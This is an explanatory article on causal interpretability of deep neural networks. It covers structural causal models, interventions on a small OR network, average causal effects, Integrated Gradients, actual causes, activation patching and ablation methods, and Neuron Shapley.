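# Causal interpretability of deep neural networks: explaining predictions by intervention, without retraining

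## A trained network as a causal model

A deep neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Programmers choose the layout of the layers. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers that govern the layers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. There may be billions of weights. The trained network often works very well, but it comes with no explanation of why it produced one output rather than another.

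Researchers in causal interpretability look for that account by experiment. They take a trained network, leave its weights unchanged, alter something inside it while it runs, and record what happens to the output. The field overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, the broader effort to reverse-engineer what networks compute. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal testing as manipulating internal signals and then measuring how the behaviour changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the first signs of the current wave of research to 2017 and 2018, when researchers started forcing single neurons on or off. Before then, researchers studying large networks had mostly drawn pictures of what neurons respond to, or trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read information from the internal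 numbers. They often did not test their claims causally.

Some authors use "causal interpretability" more broadly. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) includes questions about what a model would have decided after training on different inputs or with different settings. Answering these directly requires training the network again. The narrower sense covers a single trained network, and the questions are which of its parts produced a given output and whether a simpler process describes what all the parts do together.

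### Neurons, layers and logits

The smallest working unit of a network is the neuron, which computes a single number, its activation. A neuron takes activations from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same earlier activations as input. In a feedforward network, activations pass only from input to output. A network that chooses among answers ends with one score per answer, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

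A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. After training, the same calculus gives the gradient of the output with respect to an activation, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activation from its current value.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. Each layer adds to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write the update as z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) comes from attention and m(l) from an MLP. The attention part contains several attention heads, each of which brings information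 from earlier positions into the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. The units in its hidden layer are the MLP neurons. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Because layers add to the stream, an early head can influence the logits directly through the sum and indirectly through later layers that take the stream as input.

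A *component* is any part of a network whose value an experimenter can set. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a convolutional filter (a pattern detector that an image network slides across the picture), or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons). Mueller and colleagues mostly reserve the term for neurons and attention heads.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

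McGrath and colleagues give the standard formal definition of a structural causal model (SCM). It consists of exogenous variables U, set from outside and not explained by the model; endogenous variables V, set within the model; a function v_i = f_i(pa_i) that computes each endogenous variable from the values pa_i of its parents; and a probability distribution P(u) over the exogenous variables.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill:

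- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat (3). Now suppose someone sets the flame to 1 by other means, such as the kerosene and match in the encyclopedia's example. To represent this, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and solve again. The meat comes out rare (1), while the gas level stays at 3. This is an *intervention*. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(v = c) sets the variable v to the value c, cuts it off from its usual causes, and recomputes everything downstream. Intervening differs from observing because a cook who sees a low flame on a lit grill can infer that the knob is at 1, but can infer nothing about the knob after forcing the flame low.

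A feedforward network fits the definition of a structural causal model (SCM) exactly. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state this as a proposition and call it trivial. The neurons are the endogenous variables, the weighted sums and nonlinearities are the functions, and whatever determined the input is exogenous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also includes the distribution of inputs in the model, because it determines which behaviour needs explaining. A language model run on arithmetic prompts and the same model run on factual questions are then two different SCMs with identical weights, and a finding about one need not hold for the other. Recurrent networks must first be unrolled over time to remove the loops, and networks that draw random numbers as they run need extra exogenous variables for the noise.

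The causal model of an ordinary feedforward network is deterministic. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation, and that randomness arises only when the experimenter samples inputs or interventions.

A trained network is easier to analyze causally than the systems studied in most sciences that use causal models. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecological study, uses records of past events rather than an experiment. Its estimate of what an intervention would do therefore depends on a graph of all the causal paths from exposure to outcome, including unobserved common causes, and the graph may be wrong. McGrath and colleagues describe almost the reverse situation for networks, where the analyst knows the causal model down to the last parameter, can read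 every variable at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, likewise contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can set "with perfect precision and accuracy".

Experiments on a network therefore have a different purpose from experiments elsewhere, which test whether a causal link exists. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on single neurons reveals links to all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces the known architecture. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in one sense, all the low-level causal facts are known from the start. Researchers still need a description that a person can follow and a way to tell which of the many links mattered for a given output.

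### The OR network

A network small enough to work by hand makes the definitions concrete. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes x1 OR x2, which is 1 if at least one input is 1:

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)
- y = h1 + h2 − g

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | g | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

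The sum h1 + h2 is the number of inputs that are on. When both are on, the sum is 2, which is one too many, and g removes the extra 1.

On the input (1, 1), the intervention do(h1 = 0) replaces the equation for h1 with h1 = 0. The inputs and h2 = ReLU(1) = 1 keep their values, because an intervention only affects variables downstream of it. Downstream, g falls from 1 to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so y = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The output is unchanged because g fell by exactly as much as h1 did. An analyst who forgot to recompute g would get y = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and conclude that h1 was decisive. On the input (1, 0), the same intervention does lower y from 1 to 0. A component's effect therefore depends on the input, and reporting the effect without the input can mislead.

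The *base input* is the input whose output we want to explain, here (1, 1). We could set h1 to any value, but the replacement value 0 is also the value h1 takes on the input (0, 1). An input that supplies replacement activations is a *source input*. Using a source input guarantees that the network produces the replacement value on some input, whereas do(h1 = 57) is just as easy to carry out but much harder to interpret. Many papers call the two inputs clean and corrupted, and either one can be the base or the source. Asiaee, for example, copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, so the corrupted prompt is the base.

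Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that a gradient is the limit of an intervention's effect divided by the size of the change, as the change shrinks to zero. On the input (0, 0), the gradient of y with respect to h1 is 1, because g is off and y rises one for one with h1. Extrapolating from this gradient gives y = 2 under do(h1 = 2), but the intervention switches g on, and y reaches only 1.

### Responding, affecting, and causes in the world

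The question of what a neuron "does" can mean three things. One is what the neuron responds to, that is, which inputs make its activation high. Activation maximisation, described by Moraffah and colleagues, searches for the input x, of fixed length, that makes a chosen neuron's activation as large as possible. Probes address the related question of whether some property of the input can be decoded from the activations. The table shows that g responds when both inputs are on. Knowing what a neuron responds to does not establish how the rest of the network uses its activation.

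The table is a poor guide to what the output depends on. Since y = h1 + h2 − g, raising g by one always lowers y by one. Yet over the four inputs, equally weighted, g and y have a correlation of +1/3, because g is 1 only when y is 1. Someone who only watched the network run might well guess that g raises the output.

A neuron can also correlate with the output without affecting it. If we add a neuron k = ReLU(x1) to the OR network and connect its output to nothing, its activation equals that of h1 on every input, so it has the same correlation with y (about 0.58). But do(k = c) leaves y unchanged for every c. The two correlate because they have a common cause, x1. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal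 is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Intervening on the layer can distinguish the two cases, though only for the prompts and replacement values tested.

Joshi and colleagues rank counterfactual claims above these. Such claims describe what the output *would have been* for the same prompt under an intervention nobody ran, and they regard them as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a raw activation in a deterministic network, since one can rerun the prompt with the activation set and read the result. The worry is stronger when the claim concerns a concept ("had the model treated the request as harmful"), because someone must first establish which activations represent the concept.

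The third meaning concerns the world outside the computer. Suppose x1 and x2 record fever and cough, and y is a prediction of influenza. Influenza causes fever in patients, but in the network the recorded value for fever causes the prediction, so do(x1 = 0) changes that value and not the patient's temperature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses one symbol for the true feature of an object and another for the number that enters the algorithm. Its simplest example is f(x1, x2) = x1 on data where the two features are always equal, so x2 predicts the output perfectly but has no influence on it. The only causal assumption in the analysis is that inputs cause outputs, so it applies however the true features are related.

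*Null importance* (2026) similarly distinguishes a feature that changes a fitted prediction function from one that has a causal effect on the outcome, and separates both from mere statistical association. McGrath and colleagues note that treating a network as a causal model does not mean claiming that it has learned a causal model of its training data, a caveat that applies to the whole field.

One model can include both kinds of cause if it also describes how the world produces the inputs. Geiger and colleagues sketch such a model for a classifier that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. Variables for food, service, noise and ambience affect the text of the review, which affects the neurons and, through them, the predicted rating. The effect of good food on the predicted rating is then well defined, but it depends on assumptions about diners and how they write, which can't be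 checked from the network's weights.

### Attributions, simpler models and faithfulness

The *output metric* is the number whose change the experimenter records. For the OR network, it can be y. For a language model, it is often the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. If m(x) is the metric on base input x, the effect of setting component z to value v is m(x | do(z = v)) − m(x). Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign. The choice of metric can determine whether an intervention has a measured effect. On the input (1, 1), do(g = 0) raises y from 1 to 2, which is an effect of 1 if the metric is y, but 0 if the metric only records whether y is at least 1.

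An *attribution* gives each input feature or component a number for its share in producing the output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define attribution as the effect of an input feature on the output, which makes it a causal notion, and the idea extends naturally to internal components. Asiaee divides the explanations that researchers test by intervention into two classes. One class consists of attributions to components, which are claims that certain heads, neurons or connections support a behaviour. Researchers test these claims by switching components off or replacing their activations.

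The other class offers a simpler causal model of the whole computation. It has few variables, each of which has a meaning and corresponds to some part of the network. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching results. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example using a network for a Boolean task. On the input (0, 1), the network's first hidden neuron has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as false. Setting that neuron to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as true. In the Boolean model of the same task, setting an intermediate variable to true on the input (false, true) also changes the answer from false to true.

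Either kind of explanation can be right about a network's outputs but wrong about how the network computes them. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Consider a second network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). It gives the same answers as the OR network on all four inputs, but its one hidden neuron is active only when both inputs are off. The explanation "it counts the inputs that are on and corrects for double counting" is faithful to the OR network but not to this one. No method that looks only at inputs and outputs can detect the difference. Geiger and colleagues make this criticism of LIME, a popular technique that fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input and so gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, with the right measure depending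 on how the explanation will be used. It may need to be exact on some inputs for safety reasons but only approximate on others.

A list of single-component effects can miss an interaction that a simpler model can represent. On the input (1, 1), setting only h1 or only h2 to zero doesn't change y, so the list gives both a score of 0. Setting both to zero changes y from 1 to 0. A simpler model with the rule "y is 1 if either h1 or h2 is on" accounts for this.

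## Average causal effects of inputs on outputs

Inputs are the easiest part of a network to intervene on, and someone refused a loan will usually want the decision explained in terms of their application. Chattopadhyay and colleagues study the effect of one input neuron on one output neuron. They first eliminate the hidden neurons by substituting each layer's equations into the next. This leaves a smaller SCM in which the output is a single function of the inputs, y = f(x1, ..., xk). For the OR network with non-negative inputs, the function is y = min(x1 + x2, 1).

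The *average causal effect* (ACE) of setting input x_i to the value α is

ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline(x_i)

The expectation E averages the output over the values that the other inputs take in the data. The baseline averages E[y | do(x_i = α)] over the possible values of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat these values as equally likely across the input's range unless they have information that supports another distribution. A positive effect means that setting x_i to this value gives a higher output, on average, than setting it at random.

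In the OR network, let x2 be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under do(x1 = 1), the output is always 1. Under do(x1 = 0), it equals x2, which averages 0.5. The baseline is the mean of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75, so the average causal effects are +0.25 for x1 = 1 and −0.25 for x1 = 0.

### Estimating the averages

The direct way to compute E[y | do(x_i = α)] is to overwrite x_i with α in every training example, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. That takes one pass per example for every value of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a second-order Taylor expansion instead:

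E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) C)

Here μ is the average input with α in place of the mean of x_i, and ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with zeros in the row and column for x_i because x_i is held fixed. Tr sums the diagonal entries of the product. The first-order term drops out because deviations from the mean are zero on average. The means and covariances need to be computed only once.

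Computing the Hessian is slow when there are many inputs, but the formula needs only its product with C. Chattopadhyay and colleagues obtain this product by shifting the average input slightly forwards and backwards along the main directions of variation in the data and comparing the outputs. For a network with four hidden layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each computation took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.04 seconds for the exact second-order term. This 76-fold speedup compares two ways of computing the same approximation, so it does not show how close the approximation is to the true average.

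The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, and ReLU is not smooth. In a network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums, the second derivatives are zero away from the kinks, so the correction vanishes and the estimate is the output at the average input. For the OR network, this happens to be right at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, but at x1 = 0.4 it gives min(0.4 + 0.5, 1) = 0.9, while the true average is 0.7 (the mean of 0.4 and 1).

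The researchers estimate the expectation at several values of α, then fit a polynomial to the results for each input. They call this polynomial a *causal regressor* and choose its degree with a Bayesian criterion. The curve gives the effect at any other value without running the network again, its average gives the baseline, and its predictive variance shows where more interventions are needed. On the Iris flower data, the curves show that low petal widths favour one species, intermediate widths a second and high widths a third, which agrees with a decision tree trained on the same data.

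If a recurrent network's output at one step becomes its input at the next, an intervention at one step changes the inputs that follow. The means and covariances from the training data then no longer apply, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues re-estimate them by running the network over every training sequence with the chosen value in place. In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) timed this method on recurrent networks for three sets of simulated flights. It took 64.5 to 176 minutes, or 20 to 91 minutes with the faster second-order term. They cut this to 3 minutes or less by storing the statistics in advance, looking up the nearest match and approximating the Hessian from first derivatives.

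### Integrated Gradients and the case y = ab

Chattopadhyay and colleagues present their method as a remedy for a bias in earlier attributions, above all in Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed that method to fix a fault of plain gradients. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, but f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there gives x no credit. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

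IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and an input that f does not depend on gets zero. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of such axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that counterexamples to this claim have since appeared, and prove that the method is unique under other sets of axioms.

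Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue against Integrated Gradients using the function y = ab with reference input (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), the method assigns 3.5 to a and 7.5 to b. For (3, 100), it assigns 51 to a and 245 to b. (Their printed figures differ slightly because they integrate numerically.) They call the change in a's attribution misleading, since a and its reference value are the same in both cases, and they say that b causes the whole change in y between the two inputs.

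This conflates two comparisons. Between (3, 5) and (3, 100), all of the change in y is due to b, and with (3, 5) as the reference input, Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to a and 285 to b. But the printed attributions compare each input with (2, 2), so a changes too. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to y when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so an attribution to a that grows with b reflects a real interaction in the function.

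Averaging over b hides that interaction. If a ranges evenly from 0 to 4 and b averages 50, the ACE of a = 3 is (3 − 2) × 50 = 50 on both inputs, which describes neither. If b averages zero, the ACE of a is zero at every value, even though a affects the output whenever b is not zero. The OR network has the same problem. The ACE of x1 = 1 is +0.25 whether x2 is 0 or 1, but switching x1 off changes the output only when x2 is 0. Integrated Gradients, with (0, 0) as reference, does distinguish the cases, assigning x1 all the credit on (1, 0) and half on (1, 1).

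The average still has some value. On (1, 1), switching off x1 or x2 alone has no effect, just as with h1 and h2, but the ACE also includes cases where the other input is off. It measures how the network generally treats an input value, which is reasonable for an audit but doesn't suit a person asking about a single decision.

*Null importance* counts an input as causally relevant if intervening on it changes any part of the outcome's distribution, not only the mean. This would catch many of the cases where positive and negative effects cancel, but it can still miss an input that affects every individual output. Suppose the output is ab, where a and b are each −1 or 1 and b takes either value with equal probability. Then ab is also equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever the value of a, so the definition counts a as irrelevant, even though flipping a always flips the output.

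Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared the two methods on artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers cluster around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest are noise. A recurrent network with one hidden neuron classified the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. Their method gave the first three inputs scores of 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while Integrated Gradients gave them 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. To see which method was right about the third input, they replaced one input at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first input changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none. They concluded that the network did not use the third input and that correlations between inputs had distorted the Integrated Gradients scores.

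That conclusion is too strong. Integrated Gradients uses only the network's function, not correlations in the data, and it gives exactly zero to any input the function does not depend on. Unless the 0.2 was a numerical error, the third input did affect the network's score, but never by enough to change a label. The published map also leaves out negative attributions, so the zero it shows may really be a negative value. The ranking fails the same check, because the averaged method scores the second input highest even though replacing the first changed over 200 times as many predictions.

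### Inputs that depend on one another

Setting one input and averaging over the original values of the others makes sense only if the intervention doesn't change those values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that it doesn't. They allow inputs to share a hidden common cause, as neighbouring pixels do, but not to cause one another. They point out that someone could paint over one patch of a scene without changing the pixels beside it.

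Janzing and colleagues defend the same practice on more general grounds, because anyone can give the algorithm any combination of numbers, however the true features affect one another. They show that without this practice, Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, can credit an input that the function doesn't use. In their example, f(x1, x2) = x1, and the inputs are (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. On the input (1, 1), the unused x2 gets a credit of ¼ if the analyst infers a missing input from the known one, but zero if the analyst draws the missing input independently.

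The drawback is that the network has to run on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur, so training did not constrain its behaviour there. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about tests that alter pixels, since the score may drop only because the network has never seen such an image. Their own method is also open to this concern, because the straight line from a black image to the input passes through pictures that may be unlike any in the training set.

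Answering a question about the network's own computation, though, requires some unrealistic inputs. If x1 always equals x2 in the data, the functions f = x1 and f = x2 agree on every realistic input, so only an input like (0, 1) can show which one the network computes.

Intervening on inputs independently does not reliably show what causes the outcome in the world that produced the data. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when a non-zero average effect in a model identifies a direct cause of the real outcome. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data exactly, the data must reflect the causal graph faithfully, no relevant variable may be missing, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. If direct causes are missing, false positives can appear when observed variables stand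 in for them, and the causal interpretation fails when there are no stand-ins.

### Passing effects from one input to another

Reddy and colleagues object that treating inputs as independent rules out indirect effects. In their example, socioeconomic status affects education and job role, and all three affect income. An auditor might accept an effect of status on predicted income that runs through education, but not a direct one. In an ordinary network, setting status leaves the education input unchanged, so the indirect effect is zero by construction.

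To remedy this, they add connections between the input neurons that follow a known causal graph. Each round of training first trains the ordinary layers alone, then trains everything while the new connections predict each dependent input from its causes, with a penalty for departing from the recorded values. On synthetic data, the resulting total effects had an average error of 0.06 against the true ones, compared with 0.08 for Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method and 0.11 for Integrated Gradients. The true effects are those of the process that generated the data, so the result shows that the new network models that process better, but it does not explain a network that has already been trained.

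Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the network alone and model the inputs separately. They illustrate the idea with a relay race. If runner A hands over late and runner B then loses more time, B is responsible only for the delay that B added. Likewise, they express each input as a function of its causes and its own independent noise, U_j. The *intrinsic causal contribution* of an input is the additional share of the output's variance that becomes predictable once U_j is known:

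ICC(x_j | I) = [Var(E[y | U_I, U_j]) − Var(E[y | U_I])] / Var(y)

I is the set of inputs whose noise is already known. The final score is an average over different orders of revealing the noise. The method needs a causal graph with no hidden common causes, and one version also needs a second network that learns how the inputs are generated.

Saha and colleagues tested it on three small datasets by setting the inputs ranked as unimportant to zero and measuring how much the output changed. It scored 6 to 7% better than the best competitor on two datasets and tied on the third. This test sets inputs independently of one another, but an intrinsic contribution describes a different kind of change.

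Suppose x1 fully determines x2 and the network computes f = x2. All the variance in the output comes from the noise in x1, so x1 gets the entire contribution and x2 gets none, although the network never uses x1. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a method that follows causal paths between inputs, similarly gives zero to the second of two equally weighted inputs when the first fully causes it. These attributions are sensible for the combined system of world and network, but they would be false as descriptions of the network's computation.

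### Actual causes of a single prediction

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, return to the single decision. They use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which a set of inputs is an *actual cause* of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

- The inputs have the stated values and the network makes the stated prediction.
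- Changing those inputs would change the prediction, possibly while holding some other inputs at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set would do.

When the OR network receives (1, 1) and its inputs are independent, neither x1 nor x2 alone causes y = 1, but the two together do. If x1 instead causes x2 to take the same value, then x1 alone causes y = 1, because setting x1 to 0 also sets x2 to 0. The network and its prediction are the same in both cases, and only the causal model of the inputs differs.

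Holding other inputs fixed matters in the researchers' loan example. A network rates an applicant with negative cashflow as high risk. Removing the negative cashflow does not lower the rating, because in the model of the inputs this change causes unsecured exposure. With exposure held at its actual value (none), the same change lowers the rating to low risk, so negative cashflow counts as a cause.

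The number of combinations to check grows as 3^n, where n is the number of inputs. Strobel and colleagues reduce the work by computing bounds on the output for whole groups of interventions at once and discarding groups that cannot change the prediction. With a 180-second limit, their algorithm found every minimal cause in all runs with up to 28 inputs. A third of runs timed out at 30 inputs, and all did at 34. Network size made little difference. The inputs must be yes-or-no variables, and the user must supply their causal model, so a photograph with thousands of pixels is far beyond what the algorithm can handle.

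The researchers applied the algorithm to a network that flags American food-assistance cases for review. Federal rules determine 10 of the network's 20 inputs from the other 10, so the causal model is unusually easy to defend. Across the 11 distinct household profiles that the network flagged, treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious under the causal model. In synthetic tests, 5.0% of causes were spurious. The more common fault in those tests, in 74.3% of cases, was a valid cause that included more inputs than necessary. Even when the model includes the dependencies between inputs, a median of 23 causes per household is a lot for a caseworker to read.

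## Switching off or replacing internal components

Input attributions don't show what happens between the application form and the decision. For instance, scores for x1 and x2 don't show that the OR network has a neuron, g, that corrects for double counting. To study these intermediate steps, researchers intervene on the network's components. *Ablation* replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, while *activation patching* replaces it with the same component's activation on a different input.

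Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which components handle the landmark, an experimenter would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a source input, "The Louvre is in", and record its activations.
2. Run it on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output metric, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
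3. Run the base input again, but overwrite one component's activation with its recorded value from the source input.
4. Let the model recompute everything downstream.
5. Compare the metric with its value in step 2, then return to step 3 for the next component.

Ablation works the same way, except that the replacement doesn't come from a chosen source input. Both methods need a separate run for each component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an early study in which Michel and colleagues zeroed each of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT in turn and found that most contributed little.

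It is often easier to read a patching result as a fraction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the two inputs:

(m(patched) − m(base)) / (m(source) − m(base))

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it reproduced the source input's result in full.

The choice of source input determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the components that track the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. Patching misses any component that does the same thing on the source and original inputs, however much the answer depends on it. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the prompts ask which countries Angela Merkel and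 Joe Biden lead, patching will miss the components that register that the answer is a country.

The tokens of the two inputs also have to line up. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), takes its pairs from preference data, where each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. If the two answers differ in length, the library copies activations only over the length they share.

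### What to put in a component's place

The replacement value matters even in a tiny network. The table shows how replacing h1 in the OR network affects y when the input is (1, 0), for which y is normally 1.

| Replacement for h1 | Value | Fall in y | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | Effect of silencing h1 |
| Mean over the four inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | Effect of holding h1 at its average level |
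| Random sample from the four inputs | 0 or 1 | 0.5 on average | Effect of taking h1 from an unrelated input |
| Source input (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | Effect of the difference in h1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Source input (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Effect of the difference in h1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Optimised constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | Effect of the constant that does least damage over all four inputs |

The last row follows *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm performance. It can delete information that later layers would have used, or it can "spoof" those layers by giving them false information. Suppose a classifier relies on a single component to tell two equally likely inputs apart. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should output 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) under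 the usual loss function. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with complete confidence, and the loss is infinite.

Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They replace component A with the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X | do(A = a)), M(X))]

where M(X) is the network's output on input X and L is a loss that grows as the altered output moves away from the original one. The constant has no general formula, so they start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent, with the weights fixed. Zero, the mean and a random sample are also chosen without regard to the input. None of them can do better on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is only a mixture of constants.

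They compared the methods on 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss with the optimised constant was 33.0% of the loss with the mean, 17.7% of that with a random sample and 11.1% of that with zero. Since the constant carries no information about the input, the extra loss under the other methods must come from spoofing, the model's reaction to a misleading value. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the loss under zero ablation on this task.

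Replacing components with the optimised constant also gave a ranking of their importance similar to that from activation patching with source sentences that used other names (rank correlation 0.907, compared with 0.590 for replacing them with zero). Patching is harder to apply to broad behaviours, which may have no natural source input. It can also leave some information in place, because the source input resembles the base input.

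A component can get a low score from the optimised constant even when the network used it. Suppose the OR network only receives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The right output is then always 1, and fixing h1 at 1 always produces it, so the optimised loss is zero. Yet zero ablation shows that on (1, 0) the output came only through h1. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the network did not previously use for a task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste capacity.

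### Necessary and sufficient components

On the input (1, 1), y falls only if we switch off both h1 and h2, so neither neuron is *necessary* for the output. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying either neuron alone raises y from 0 to 1, so each is *sufficient* to produce the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda call these two directions noising and denoising. In noising, the base is the clean input, on which the network shows the behaviour of interest, and the source is a corrupted input on which it doesn't. The experimenter looks for patches that break the behaviour. In denoising, the two inputs are swapped, and the experimenter looks for patches that restore the behaviour.

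Noising and denoising can give opposite results. For example, the neuron g, treated as the output, computes x1 AND x2. Noising h1 lowers g from 1 to 0, so h1 is necessary for g. Denoising h1 leaves g at 0, because h2 is still off. Noising therefore finds both parts of an AND, while denoising finds both parts of an OR. Since nobody knows beforehand which structure a network contains, it makes sense to run both.

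A low score from a single ablation can be misleading because redundancy is common in language models and later components may compensate for a missing one. The forum post *how to think about activation patching* describes the reverse problem for denoising. If many heads carry the same information and the output needs only one of them, each will look important when patched on its own.

Sufficiency is also easy to misread when the component comes late in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient. The neuron's clean activation already contains the results of all the earlier computation, so the test does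 not show that the neuron could work without the head.

### Shapley values for neurons

Ablating pairs of neurons would reveal the redundancy of h1 and h2, but a network with n components has 2^n possible groups. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, condense the results for all groups into one score per component. Let N be the set of all components, and let V(S) be the network's performance when only the components in S work normally. The Shapley value of component i is

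φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size. As with Shapley values for inputs, this is the average contribution over every order of switching the components on. The scores add up to the difference in performance between the full network and one with every component switched off. A component that never makes a difference gets zero, and interchangeable components get equal scores.

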